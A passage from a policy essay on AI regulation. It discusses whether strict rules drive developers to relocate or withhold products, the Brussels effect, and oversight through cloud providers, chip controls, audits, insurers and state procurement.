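Evidence from pollution rules suggests that relocation is usually limited. In a 2017 review, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that strict environmental rules affected where some plants opened, mainly in heavily polluting industries, but the effects were small compared with other influences on trade and investment.

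Companies more often withhold a product than move. Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from European users, blaming unpredictable regulation. The social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi in August 2025 over an age-verification law that it said it couldn't afford to follow. Small companies have the strongest reason to leave small markets. But if Europe provided a fifth of the imaginary developer's $20 billion turnover, leaving would cost it $4 billion a year in revenue, far more than it would spend on testing a model and writing a framework.

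Large markets can also export their rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect and argues that it is strongest when a company can't cheaply make separate versions for different places. After the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company's terms to its American company's, which put them beyond the law's reach.

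Safety testing should spread more easily than privacy rights. A developer that tests a model for the EU has also tested the model it sells in Brazil, though it could still switch off some safeguards outside Europe. But a large market has little influence over a company that uses its model only internally, since it has no sales there to lose.

### Working through suppliers and buyers

Governments can reach some developers through the companies they depend on. Cloud providers are the most obvious of these, because a training run of 10^26 operations occupies thousands of chips for months, which the provider can see. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who could train such a model. The US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024 for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

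Chip controls show how developers can get around such rules. Lau and colleagues report that Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in data centres outside China until at least November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address the loophole. Supervising the cloud also wouldn't stop someone from altering a downloaded model on one chip, and Google, Meta and xAI have their own data centres, so they don't have to rent from a cloud provider.

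Business customers could demand an outside audit before buying. This could reach a foreign developer or one below the thresholds, if it wants those customers. Card companies already do something similar by requiring shops that accept cards to follow their data-security standard. But customers mostly care about harm to themselves, so they might insist on reliable software and ignore the risk of a biological weapon.

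Insurers could charge careless developers more, but so far some would rather avoid the risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A reckless developer can also go without insurance unless the law requires it.

Public procurement may be the easiest of these tools to use, because a government can set conditions for its own purchases without regulating anyone else. The July version of the FRONTIER Act expressly preserves state procurement rules, so California could require its suppliers to keep a detailed framework and accept independent audits even if Congress overrode SB 53. The effect would depend on how much the state buys. A $50 million contract is 0.25% of the imaginary developer's turnover, but it could matter a lot to a start-up too small to be covered by SB 53's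 main duties.
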